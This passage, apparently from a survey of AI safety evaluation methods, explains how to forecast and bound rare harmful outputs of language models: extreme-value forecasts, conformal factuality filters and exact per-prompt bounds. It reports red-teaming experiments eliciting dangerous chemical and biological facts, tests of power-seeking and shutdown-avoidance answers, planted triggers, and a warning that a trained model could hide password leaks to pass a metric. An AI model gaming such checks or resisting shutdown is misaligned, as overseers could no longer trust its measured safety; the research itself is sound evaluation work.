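The aggregate risks differ only because users send each prompt on the list exactly once. If they instead sent 10,000 independent random draws from the list, the chance of at least one failure would be 63% in every row, because it would depend only on R, as it did for models A and B. An upper bound on R therefore also bounds this chance, but a small test gives a bound too weak to be useful. After 1,000 prompts without a failure, R could still be 0.3%, and at that rate at least one failure in 100,000 prompts is practically certain.

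### Extending a line through the ten highest scores

The forecast starts with an estimate of θ for each of m test prompts. Jones and colleagues convert each estimate into a score,

ψ = −log(−log θ),

using natural logarithms. A θ of 0.0001 becomes −2.22, 0.5 becomes 0.37 and 0.99 becomes 4.60. The score can be any number, so a line drawn through the scores never leads to a probability below 0 or above 1.

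Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts in D that score above ψ. The method estimates S at the i-th highest test score as i/(m + 1). (The paper's text leaves this convention out, but Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, recovered it from one of the figures.) It then fits a straight line to the ten highest scores by least squares:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

The slope a is negative, since fewer prompts reach higher scores. Let Q be the score that one prompt in n exceeds, so that S(Q) = 1/n. Then

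log(1/n) = aQ + b,

−log n = aQ + b,

Q = −(log n + b)/a.

The paper prints the last line with log n − b, which looks like a misprint. Schwarzer and Niekum's version has a plus sign. Converting Q back gives the forecast worst-query risk, exp(−exp(−Q)).

Suppose the highest θ among 1,000 test prompts is 10^−3, the tenth highest is 10^−4, and the ten scores lie on a straight line. The top prompt is ten times as rare as the tenth, and its exponent is three quarters as large. Every further tenfold increase in n therefore multiplies the exponent by three quarters. The forecast for the highest θ is 10^−2.25, or about 0.006, among 10,000 prompts, 0.02 among 100,000 and 0.05 among a million. A test that sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would have had at most about a 10% chance of producing any failure, so it would probably have given no warning of this growth.

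We can expect a line because of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For a wide range of distributions, the highest of many independent draws tends towards one of three families. In the Gumbel family, log S is almost exactly linear for high scores. Jones and colleagues expect this family by analogy with training language models, where error falls as a power of the amount of computation. Looking for the worst of n prompts is also a kind of optimisation, so they suggest it might follow a similar law.

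The analogy is reasonable but isn't a proof. The paper's claim that log S must be linear in the tail whenever the maxima tend to the Gumbel family is also too strong. Maxima of normally distributed scores tend to the Gumbel family, but log S for a normal distribution is curved. A line through the top ten scores therefore gives forecasts that are too high further into the tail.

### Tests on Claude models

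The main experiments covered 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological agents. For each, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts designed to draw out a key fact. The experiments tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

Measuring the probability of any harmful answer takes many samples per prompt, so Jones and colleagues mostly used proxies they could compute directly from token probabilities. One proxy is the probability of a single fixed sentence that contains the fact. Its θ is usually tiny because it excludes other wordings of the same information. Another is the probability of that sentence's keyword given the words before it. This is higher, but it assumes an attacker can write the beginning of the model's answer.

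The forecasts of worst-query risk used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the risk in deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. The method fits a line to the ten highest test scores, while the log-normal baseline it was compared with fits a normal distribution to all of them. The table shows the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity | Proxy | Line through top ten | Log-normal baseline |
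|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | Fixed sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | Keyword | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk (1,000 test prompts) | Fixed sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The advantage is largest for behaviour frequency, where the baseline got worse with more test prompts. A distribution fitted to all the scores mainly describes ordinary prompts, and a small error in how high the tail reaches leads to a much larger error in how many prompts exceed a threshold.

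The forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 2,500 on average, also averaged in powers of ten. The average error fell from 2.0 with 100 test prompts to 1.3 with 1,000. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, gives only the more favourable figure of 86% within a factor of ten, for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000.

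The line underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, and the baseline did so in 72%. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a deployment look safer than it is. Jones and colleagues treat a 50% rate of underestimates as the sign of an unbiased method. But a perfect estimate of Q would be too low in about 63% of deployments, because the chance that none of n prompts exceeds the one-in-n level is (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 37%.

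Schwarzer and Niekum explain why the line tends to come out high. The method treats the top score among 1,000 prompts as a one-in-1,001 event, but the true chance of a score that high, averaged on the logarithmic scale that the fit uses, is about one in 1,780. The line therefore makes high scores look more common than they are. This bias errs on the side of caution, but a developer can't rely on it as a safety margin because its size depends on the fitting procedure and the shape of the tail.

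In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they estimated θ by sampling, usually with 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts, and counted an answer as harmful if it contained the keyword. The forecast's average error for worst-query risk was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for the assumption that the worst deployment prompt would be no riskier than the worst test prompt. When the highest θ rose from below one half in the test to above it in deployment, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

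These results are closer to the harm that matters, but sampling noise affects them. If all 10,000 prompts had a θ of 1% and each were sampled 100 times, the highest observed frequency would usually be 6% or 7%. The forecast and the result it is compared with both use such frequencies, so comparing them can't show how far the true worst-query risk lies below both.

Another set of experiments involved no attacker. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, under 100,000 system prompts for ordinary uses such as sales or medicine. Here θ is the probability of choosing the misaligned option. The average absolute error was 0.05 for the line and 0.12 for the baseline. Developers most need forecasts for questions where no test prompt had produced a θ above one half. On those questions the gap was narrower, with an error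 of 0.14 for the line and 0.18 for the baseline.

### Real users' prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They used 85,601 prompts marked as toxic and defined θ as the probability that the answer begins with a word from a list of offensive terms. With 44 test prompts, the forecast was too low for all eleven models. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was least accurate, the actual worst-query risk was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast, depending on the model.

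This was a harsh test because it used only 44 prompts, less than half as many as the smallest test set that Jones and colleagues used. The ten highest scores make up nearly a quarter of those prompts, which is a large share to treat as the tail. But larger test sets didn't reliably fix the problem. In another experiment, which used a similar score and one of the same models, each deployment was ten times the size of the test set. The forecasts were too low on average from test sets of 1,000 prompts, about right from 5,000 and too high from 25,000.

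Curvature in the tail can make the forecast too high or too low. A more dangerous error occurs when the test set happens to miss a rare, risky kind of prompt (a planted trigger is the extreme case), because the line then describes only the milder prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum built an example in which users try to extract a secret password and 0.32% of the prompts are specially optimised attacks. A test of 44 prompts usually contains none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 usually contains at least one.

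To fix this, they changed the model instead of the forecast. They fine-tuned a small model until the line predicted its worst scores, which cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. They warn that a model trained this way could lower its measured scores without becoming safer, for instance by revealing the password later in the answer. They found no such leaks in a separate check of longer answers from a larger model trained the same way.

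*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) addresses the weakness of the fixed-sentence proxy by estimating the probability of any answer that a judge considers harmful. It uses importance sampling with an altered version of the model that complies more often, which takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) likewise suggests using its own, more precise estimates of θ in the forecast.

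Angell and colleagues tested predictions for new prompts on 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. They used θ on a random 30% of these 7,725 prompts to predict how likely the highest θ among n prompts from the remaining 70% was to exceed various thresholds. The predictions were accurate, but the task was much easier than Jones and colleagues' because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first and almost every request had rewordings in both.

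### No named prompt and no confidence level

A forecast of 0.02 for the worst of 100,000 prompts means that about one prompt in 100,000 has a θ of at least 0.02. The forecast can't be used to tell whether a particular prompt is that one. Even a measurement on a very similar prompt may not help. For Qwen2.5-7B, Angell and colleagues estimated a θ of 0.0002 for a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, and 0.45 for the worst of its 25 rewordings.

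Pernice and Aranguri, who estimate rare failures on single prompts, suggest that the straight line may reflect how harmfulness varies across the prompts in a dataset more than how a model's answers vary in a given situation. If so, a line fitted to one collection of prompts may not fit another, though this is no objection to a forecast about D.

The forecast also has no confidence level. The theory behind it describes what happens as the sample size grows without limit, so it doesn't guarantee the accuracy of a forecast made from ten scores in a test of 1,000. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among future improvements.

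Without an assumption about the tail, we can guarantee much less. Suppose we know θ exactly for m random test prompts. By the same reasoning as for a test with no failures, we can be 95% confident that at most 1 − 0.05^(1/m) of the prompts in D are riskier than every prompt in the test. For 1,000 test prompts, this share is 0.3%. A deployment of 90,000 prompts could therefore contain an expected 270 that are riskier than anything in the test, and unless we assume the straight line, we can't rule out that all of them fail every time.

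Even a developer who knew the line exactly would need to allow for chance variation in which prompts arrive. For a 95% chance that no prompt in the deployment exceeds the forecast, the developer would have to read the line at about 20n instead of n. In the example with 1,000 test prompts, this raises the forecast for a deployment of 100,000 prompts from 0.02 to 0.07.

### When the deployment differs from the test

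Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. They defend this assumption by arguing that, for many risks, past prompts should resemble future ones, so developers can build test sets from earlier usage or a small trial release. They acknowledge that attackers adapt to the model and that users find new applications, but their experiments cover neither.

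OpenAI's Deployment Simulation method uses earlier traffic in this way. It takes recent conversations, removes the old model's answer and has the new model write another. The share of bad answers is a forecast that OpenAI can check against real traffic after release. Using recent conversations makes the test prompts more realistic, but the method forecasts only an average frequency, so it doesn't show the spread of θ.

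Schwarzer and Niekum prove that test and deployment distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still have very different worst scores in a large enough deployment, so a close overall match isn't enough to forecast the worst case. In their construction, a new and much riskier kind of prompt makes up only two in every N prompts in a deployment of size N. A limit on the difference in the tail does help. If prompts above any high score are at most ρ times as common in deployment as in the test, the developer can allow for this by reading the line at ρn instead of n.

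The deployments in the experiments were at most about a thousand times the size of the test sets, so a developer could have tested every prompt. Jones and colleagues reply that they needed the true answers to check the forecasts, and that reaching billions of prompts requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a millionfold increase, twice as far on that plot as their longest test of worst-query risk. A slight curve in the tail could matter much more over that distance.

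They also consider searching directly for prompts that cause failures. A search can turn up failures too rare to matter in practice, or miss common ones by covering the wrong prompts, so they see search and forecasting as making different assumptions about what the test has missed. They suggest continuing to forecast after release, using the highest θ seen so far as a warning and refitting the line as real prompts arrive. Refitting would let the developer check whether the tail is still straight and would make the forecast less sensitive to changes in what users ask.

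## A factuality guarantee that holds on average

Conformal factuality changes a model's answers, whereas the methods described so far only measure its failures. It deletes the least certain claims from each answer, removing enough that everything left is correct with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, built it on conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that use labelled examples to control the error rate of any predictor. Here a failure is an answer that still contains a false claim after the deletions, and the method keeps the average failure rate at or below a limit α.

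### How the filter works

The model answers a prompt, and a language model then splits the answer into separate claims. Mohri and Hashimoto used GPT-4 for both steps. Each claim gets a score for how likely it is to be true. Mohri and Hashimoto's most promising score came from sampling five more answers to the same prompt and counting how many contained the claim. The filter deletes every claim that scores at or below a threshold and merges the rest into a shorter answer.

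To set the threshold, people check every claim in the answers to n calibration prompts, which come from the same distribution as the prompts the filter will face later. For each calibration prompt, the tester records r, the score of the highest-scoring false claim, or zero if every claim is true. A threshold of r or more would remove all the false claims from that answer. The tester sorts the n values of r from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

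⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up.

Suppose nine calibration prompts give these values of r:

0, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.38, 0.45, 0.52, 0.66, 0.83.

For α = 0.2, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is 0.66. If a new answer has five claims, with scores of 0.95, 0.81, 0.70, 0.58 and 0.30, the filter keeps the three that score above 0.66. The shortened answer is wrong only if one of those three is false, which would mean the new prompt's r is above 0.66.

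The new prompt comes from the same distribution as the other nine, so if we sort all ten values of r, the new prompt's value is equally likely to land in any of the ten places. The filter succeeds if that value is among the lowest eight, which has probability 80%. In general, the probability of success is between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), as long as no two prompts have the same r. This holds even if the scores are poor, but false claims then rank highly, so the threshold rises and the filter deletes more.

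Lowering α also makes the filter delete more claims. At α = 0.1 the threshold is 0.83, and only one of the five claims remains. At α = 0.05 the threshold would be the tenth of nine values, which doesn't exist, so the filter has to delete every claim. Avoiding this requires at least 19 calibration prompts for a 95% guarantee and at least 99 for a 99% guarantee.

Mohri and Hashimoto checked GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets. On biographies, about a quarter of the original answers were free of errors. The filter raised this to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. On mathematics problems, it raised the error-free share by about 15 percentage points by deleting about 10% of the claims. The shortened biographies can be bare. One paragraph about a Romanian activist and historian shrank to his nationality, his activism, his region of origin and the years of his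 birth and death.

### One probability, two random draws

The 80% in the example covers the draw of the nine calibration prompts as well as the draw of the new prompt. Once the tester has calibrated the filter, the threshold is fixed, and its true success rate may be above or below 80%. If r varies continuously, the chance that nine calibration prompts produce a threshold with a success rate below x is

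9x⁸(1 − x) + x⁹.

At x = 0.7 this is 0.196, so about one tester in five would get a filter that succeeds less than 70% of the time. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 prompts into a calibration half and a test half, and found that the success rate had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Some of that variation comes from having only 25 test prompts.

A larger calibration set reduces this problem. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) shows how to bound the true error rate with a chosen confidence over the random draw of the calibration set. With 999 calibration examples and a target error rate of 5%, the true error rate is at most about 6.2% with 95% confidence. This is the same as the Clopper–Pearson bound for 49 errors in 999 trials.

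The guarantee averages over new prompts, no matter how large the calibration set is. Statisticians call this a marginal guarantee. A conditional guarantee would mean that θ(x) ≤ α for the particular prompt x.

### Correct 90% of the time, or 9%

Suppose 90% of questions are about famous people and the filtered answers to them are correct 99% of the time. The other 10% are about obscure people, and those answers are correct only 9% of the time. The overall success rate is

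0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.90.

The 90% guarantee holds exactly, yet someone who asks about an obscure person gets a false claim 91% of the time.

The score that counts repeated claims could easily produce a gap like this. It measures how consistently the model makes a claim, so it works badly when the model makes the same mistake every time, as several did with the seahorse emoji. The false claim then appears in all five extra answers and gets the highest possible score, so the filter can't delete it without deleting everything else too. At a 90% guarantee, up to a tenth of calibration prompts can behave like this without forcing the threshold up to the top score.

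Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, looked for such gaps in 8,516 short biographies by GPT-3.5-Turbo. A language model checked the claims against Wikipedia passages. The scores were too weak to support a standard of no errors, so an answer passed if at most three false claims remained. With a single threshold for everyone, answers were substantially less reliable for people whose Wikipedia pages received fewer views, who probably also appeared less often in the model's training data. Pages with fewer than 100 views in a month made up only 1.5% of the sample, so they barely affected the average error rate.

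Vovk measured a similar gap in a spam filter with a target error rate of 5%. Over eight random splits of the data, the average error rate was 5.75%, but it was 3.64% for ordinary email and 9.06% for spam. It was 6.70% for messages with few dollar signs and 2.86% for those with many.

Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Risk Control*, warn that a system prompt with a good average score can still produce very toxic answers for some users. They also bound other quantities, such as the average score among the worst 15% of answers, or the difference between the median scores of two groups of users. These bounds are useful for graded scores. But with pass or fail labels and one answer per prompt, the failure rate among the worst 15% is R/0.15 (or 1, if R is above 15%), so it adds no information beyond R.

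### Why no filter can cover every prompt

For an important class of distributions, a theorem rules out improving the filter so that it keeps θ(x) at or below α on every prompt. Vovk proved it by adapting a lemma from Lei and Wasserman's *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012), and *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) restates and extends the theorem.

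The theorem concerns a method that sees n labelled examples and a new input x, then gives a set of possible labels for x. It makes three assumptions:

- The set must contain the correct label with probability at least 1 − α given x, for almost every x.
- This must hold whatever distribution the examples come from.
- No single input has positive probability, as when inputs are measurements on a continuous scale.

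Under these assumptions, at almost every x, the set must include each possible label with probability at least 1 − α. If the labels are "true" and "false" and α is 0.1, the method must include "false" at least 90% of the time, even for statements that are always true. If the label is a number, the expected length of the prediction interval is infinite.

For the proof, suppose a method did better and left out "false" noticeably more than 10% of the time on some set E of inputs. No single input has positive probability, so we can shrink E until it has a tiny but positive probability, say one in a billion. Now suppose every statement in E were false and everything outside E stayed the same. A sample of 1,000 examples has only a one-in-a-million chance of including anything from E, so, as with a planted trigger, the sample would almost certainly look the same after this change. The method would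 therefore leave out "false" on E about as often as before. Each omission would now be an error, so the error rate on E would be above 10% and the guarantee would fail.

One kind of method does satisfy the theorem's requirements by including every label with probability 1 − α and no labels otherwise. The equivalent claim filter would delete the whole answer 90% of the time and leave it untouched the other 10%. Its failure probability would be at most 10% on every prompt, but nobody would want to use it.

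### Prompts can repeat, but rarely do

Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply to prompts, because a prompt is a finite string of tokens and so every prompt that D can produce has positive probability. Vovk points out that a method can get around the theorem for such inputs by calibrating on earlier copies of exactly the same input. For a 90% guarantee, it needs at least nine copies. A busy medical chatbot might receive nine copies of a common question about vaccines, but collecting nine copies of a prompt with a probability of one in a billion would take about 9 billion calibration prompts.

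For rare prompts, the argument about the altered world still works if we replace E with the single prompt x. Let p be the probability of x under D. The chance that n calibration prompts include x is at most n · p. In the altered world, every claim the model makes in reply to x is false, so a filter with a per-prompt guarantee must delete the whole answer with probability at least 1 − α. In the real world, it must therefore delete the whole answer with probability at least

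1 − α − n · p.

With α = 0.1, n = 1,000 and p = 10^−9, this is 0.899999. The impossibility result therefore applies almost unchanged to any prompt unlikely to appear in the calibration data.

Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, study the cases in between. Their task is to give a confidence interval for the average outcome at a new input, which is θ(x) when the outcomes are passes and failures. The answer depends on M, roughly the number of distinct inputs needed to make up most of the distribution. If M is far larger than n², a sample of n almost never contains the same input twice, and the average width of the intervals can't approach zero. If M is far smaller than n², the smallest achievable width is proportional to

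M^(1/4) / n^(1/2).

Narrow intervals are then possible even if most inputs are absent from the sample, because the inputs that repeat show how far to trust a model of the rest. With 1,000 calibration prompts, narrow intervals are possible up to around a million distinct prompts. For the 10^500 random prefixes in LLMCert-B, they would require about 10^250 draws.

The lower bound on the width also depends on how much the outcome varies for a fixed prompt, so it is small when failures are rare and zero when decoding is deterministic. But Lee and Barber's intervals only need to contain θ(x) for most new prompts, which is already easier than containing it for every prompt.

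If similar inputs have similar error rates, a method can learn about an input from its neighbours. Lei and Wasserman use an assumption of this kind to construct prediction sets that approach conditional validity as the data grow. The assumption is risky for prompts, though. The questions "Is there an octopus emoji?" and "Is there a seahorse emoji?" are nearly identical, but only the octopus emoji exists.

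### Guarantees for groups

Barber and colleagues consider a weaker goal, a guarantee for every group of inputs that makes up at least a fraction δ of the distribution. A simple way to achieve this is to reduce the overall error rate to α · δ, which is enough by the earlier arithmetic for groups. For 90% accuracy in every group that makes up at least 10% of prompts, the filter would need to be 99% accurate overall. That takes at least 99 calibration prompts, and with exactly 99 the threshold is the largest r among them, so the filter may delete a lot.

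They prove that, for continuous inputs, essentially no method can do better than this simple approach. This is because the guarantee must hold for every group, including groups nobody would think of. If we took a long list of examples with no repeated inputs and picked out those with the most unusual outcomes, their inputs would also form a group, and the guarantee would have to hold for that group too.

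Controlling the error rate within each group is much easier if the tester defines the groups before calibration. Vovk's method calibrates each group separately, comparing a new input only with calibration examples from its own group. When Vovk did this for email and spam, the error rates became 5.10% for email and 5.15% for spam. The main drawback is the amount of data needed, since Vovk advises against groups with fewer than about 100 examples. Biographies with under 100 page views make up 1.5% of the sample, so a tester would need around 6,700 random calibration prompts to get 100 from that group.

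Calibrating the threshold by group also deletes more claims about the groups the model knows least about. When Cherian and colleagues let the threshold depend on page views, the error rate matched its target at every level of popularity, but the filter kept fewer claims about obscure people and more about popular ones. In the example with two groups, separate calibration would raise accuracy from 9% to 90% for obscure people but lower it from 99% to about 90% for famous people, because their threshold could now be more lenient. A tester who wants to avoid that drop can set a stricter α for the famous group.

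A prompt may belong to several groups at once, so Barber and colleagues use the strictest threshold among all the groups that contain it. This works well if the collection of groups is simple enough for the amount of data. If the groups can divide the examples in almost any way, the method does no better than the simple approach. The guarantee within each group still holds only on average.

### Guarantees for reweighted prompts

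Cherian and colleagues use a more flexible method that includes groups as a special case. Instead of a single number, the threshold is a formula based on features of the prompt and answer, such as their length. They fit the formula by quantile regression, which here aims to place a fraction 1 − α of the values of r below the threshold. Let X stand for the features, and let S be 1 if the filtered answer is acceptable and 0 if not. The guarantee is

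E[f(X) · (S − (1 − α))] = 0

for every function f in a class the tester chooses in advance.

If f is never negative, the guarantee holds for the distribution you get by multiplying each prompt's probability by f(X) and rescaling the total to 1. A function that equals 1 inside a group and 0 outside gives the guarantee for that group. For the biographies, the class included polynomials in the number of page views, so the guarantee would also hold if people asked about each person in proportion to that person's page views.

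The earlier bound of c · R covers any reweighting but gets looser as c grows. The bound here stays at α but covers only the reweightings in the class. If questions about famous and obscure people became equally common, the single threshold from the example would give 54% correct answers, while a threshold calibrated with both groups in the class would still give 90%.

A class containing every possible f would amount to a guarantee for every prompt, so the impossibility theorem would apply again. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) restates that limit, and *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes restricted classes as a partial way around it. Larger classes also increase computation time and can reduce the number of claims kept.

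### Lower promises and abstention

A 90% guarantee sometimes leaves almost nothing of an answer. In one example from Cherian and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo explained how often people need a shingles vaccine. The filter deleted nearly the whole answer at 90% but kept nearly all of it at 63%. Across a set of medical questions, filtering at a fixed 90% kept 24% of claims on average, or 39% after the team improved the scores. When they instead let the stated probability vary from prompt to prompt, aiming to keep at least 70% of the claims, it ranged from about 50% to 85%.

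A figure of 63% attached to one answer means that, among prompts given a figure between 60% and 65%, about that share of the answers are correct. It doesn't guarantee a 63% chance of a correct answer on each prompt, since 63 of 100 such prompts could always get a correct answer and the other 37 never get one. In this experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo judged correctness by comparing claims with reference answers, many of them written by a language model.

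The filter can also abstain by deleting every claim, and an empty answer counts as correct. If 20% of answers end up empty and 10% of all answers contain a false claim, then 12.5% of the non-empty answers contain one. This may matter little for Mohri and Hashimoto's biographies, most of which lost about half their claims.

In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) instead bounds the error rate among answered questions. Eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters gave a confidence score with each multiple-choice answer. If the score was below a threshold, the system deferred the question to a human. Shen chose the thresholds with 200 calibration questions per dataset, using Clopper–Pearson bounds and dividing the permitted error among the candidate thresholds.

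At a 20% limit on errors, only 3 of the 22 combinations of model and dataset received a certificate, and none did at 10%. Much of this is due to the sample size. With 20 candidate thresholds and all 200 questions answered, a 10% certificate allows at most 8 errors, an observed rate of 4%. A certificate can also require deferring many questions. Qwen2.5-14B received one on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but had to defer 56% of them.

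### A threshold moved to other questions

All these averages assume that new prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts. To test what happens when they don't, Shen chose thresholds on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and reused them on TruthfulQA. All five models in this test exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points.

Only two of the five models, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-7B, had certificates on ARC. The 14B model's certified threshold let it answer 99.8% of the ARC questions, with an error rate of 8.1%. On TruthfulQA, the same threshold gave an error rate of 21.3%, but with 617 test questions, the excess of 1.3 points could be chance.

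The 7B model's error rate of 30.8% is too far above the limit to be due to chance. Its reused threshold may have been looser than the certified one, since the test included models that had no certified threshold to reuse. But to meet the limit, a stricter threshold would have to defer at least another 13% of the TruthfulQA questions, even if every additional deferred answer was wrong. The model's confidence was only slightly better than guesswork at separating right answers from wrong ones, so its error rate would very probably have exceeded the limit with the certified threshold too.

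Unlike the gap between famous and obscure people, this failure comes from a change in the distribution. Qwen2.5-7B can illustrate both problems. When it answers every question, it gets 12.1% of ARC questions and 30.8% of TruthfulQA questions wrong. If D contains nine ARC questions for every TruthfulQA question, the average error rate is 14%, so a 20% limit holds on D even though the error rate on its TruthfulQA questions is higher than 20%. If D contains only ARC questions, a certificate for D doesn't cover TruthfulQA.

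The two problems also have different remedies. For unevenness, the tester can treat TruthfulQA as a separate group and calibrate on it alone. For a change of distribution, the tester needs information about the new prompts. Zollo and colleagues give the example of a hospital that has its own unlabelled notes and labelled notes from another hospital. It can reweight the labelled notes to match its own mix of cases, provided that the model's risk on any given note is the same at both hospitals. Reweighting works only if the old data include the kinds of prompt that appear in the new setting. A set of school science questions, for example, can't be reweighted to represent questions about common misconceptions in law.

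## Bounds computed for one prompt at a time

A guarantee for a group of prompts still bounds only the average failure rate over that group. To bound θ(x) for a particular prompt x, a tester needs evidence about x itself, most simply by collecting many answers to x. If each answer is a fresh random draw, each fails with probability θ(x), so the Clopper–Pearson formula applies to θ(x) as it did to R. If 299 answers contain no failures, θ(x) is at most 1% with 95% confidence.

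A tester can repeat this for other prompts. Testing 1,000 prompts takes 299,000 answers, and the 95% confidence applies to each bound separately, as it did for the 250 LLMCert-B certificates. If the tester divides the permitted error in the same way so that all 1,000 bounds hold at once with 95% confidence, each prompt needs 986 clean answers instead of 299. Even then, the answers don't give a bound for any prompt the tester hasn't run, and collecting more answers to the same prompts wouldn't change that.

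Nazeri and colleagues point out two weaknesses of repeated sampling when failures are rare. The interval's lower end stays at zero until the first failure appears, and each new failure makes the interval jump, so more data can temporarily make the bounds worse. The bounds are also correct only with the stated confidence. Importance sampling can handle rarer failures. Angell and colleagues can use it to estimate a θ(x) of around 0.0001 from 500 answers, but the estimate may be too high or too low, so it is not a bound.

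### Adding up the harmful answers

Someone who can see a model's token probabilities can calculate the exact probability of any answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Two different complete answers can't both be the result of one draw, so their probabilities add. If a search finds one harmful answer with probability 0.002 and another with probability 0.0005, then θ(x) is at least 0.0025. This bound has no confidence level because it is calculated from known probabilities, not estimated from random samples.

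Nazeri and colleagues build their method on this fact. They treat all possible answers to x as a tree, in which each branch adds one token, and search part of it for harmful answers. The total probability of the harmful answers found can't exceed θ(x), however crude the search. They also assume that once a partial answer is harmful, no continuation can make it harmless. They can therefore stop searching a branch when the partial answer becomes harmful and count its full probability.

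They compared this with repeated sampling, allowing each method about 1,000 generated tokens. That is enough for 12 to 70 complete answers, depending on their length. The table shows results at temperature 1, with the model restricted to its ten most probable tokens at each step.

| Model | Subject of the request | 95% interval from repeated answers | Certain lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | Explosives | 0 to 0.264 | 2.3 × 10^−14 |
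| Llama 3.2 3B | Explosives | 0 to 0.052 | 4.3 × 10^−7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Hacking Wi-Fi | 0 to 0.092 | 7.9 × 10^−10 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Bank robbery | 0 to 0.102 | 1.8 × 10^−8 |

The lower bounds prove that these models can produce an answer the judge classifies as harmful, but not that such an answer is likely enough to matter. For the second row, the two methods together place θ(x) between one in 2 million and one in 20, a range that includes both negligible and serious risks. The first three judges were simple lists of banned words, so a refusal that named one of the listed chemicals or programs would count as harmful.

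*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) uses the same kind of bound for a different failure, in which a model reproduces training text almost word for word. It notes that a lower bound of zero is also valid. A search that finds nothing is therefore no evidence that a prompt is safe, and such a claim needs an upper bound.

### Searching from the most probable answer down

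*BEAVER*, by Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, describes a program of the same name that gets an upper bound by also adding up the good answers. Let F be the total probability of the answers found to fail and G the total probability of those found to pass. Whatever remains is unresolved and could go either way, so

F ≤ θ(x) ≤ 1 − G.

In the version from November 2026, the search begins with an empty answer, which has probability 1, and repeats these steps:

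1. Take the most probable unresolved item, which may be a partial or a complete answer.
2. If it is partial, run the model once to get the probability of every possible next token, and replace the item with all its one-token extensions.
3. If it is complete, apply the judge and add its probability to F or G.
4. Stop when every unresolved item has a probability at or below a chosen tolerance, or when the budget of model runs is used up.

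Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate this with an invented model that has to write a command that lists all the files in a folder. An answer fails if it contains "rm" (which deletes files), "chmod" (which changes permissions) or the name of the system's password file. The tolerance is 0.08.

The first run of the model gives six possibilities: "ls" with probability 0.60, "echo" with 0.15, "rm" with 0.12, "chmod" and "cat" with 0.05 each, and an empty answer with 0.03. "ls" is the most probable, so the program expands it next. That gives "ls -la" with 0.36, "ls" as a complete answer with 0.18, and "ls -R" with 0.06. The table shows how the bounds change from there.

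| Action | F (lower bound on θ) | 1 − G (upper bound on θ) |
|---|---|---|
| Expand the empty answer, "ls" and "ls -la" | 0 | 1 |
| Judge "ls -la" (0.30): passes | 0 | 0.70 |
| Judge "ls" (0.18): passes | 0 | 0.52 |
| Expand "echo", "rm", "echo ~" and "rm -rf" | 0 | 0.52 |
| Judge "echo ~" (0.10): passes | 0 | 0.42 |
| Expand "rm -rf /home" | 0 | 0.42 |
| Judge "rm -rf /home" (0.09): fails | 0.09 | 0.42 |

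The search stops after eight runs of the model because the largest unresolved items have a probability of only 0.06. The probabilities of all the unresolved items add up to 0.33, which is the gap between the bounds. If the program also applied the judge to partial answers, it could reject "rm" and "chmod" as soon as they appeared, which would save three runs and raise the lower bound to 0.17. "echo ~" passes although it doesn't list any files, because this judge checks only for the three forbidden strings.

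The bounds are valid no matter when the search stops. Expanding a partial answer divides its probability among its extensions, which changes neither bound. Each verdict raises the lower bound or lowers the upper one.

Taking the most probable item first also reaches a given tolerance with the fewest expansions. To reach that tolerance, any search of this kind must expand every partial answer with a probability above it. A partial answer is never more probable than a shorter one it extends, so the program reaches all of these before any others and expands nothing else. At a tolerance of 0.001, there are fewer than 1,000 such partial answers of each length, or fewer than 32,000 in total for answers of up to 32 tokens.

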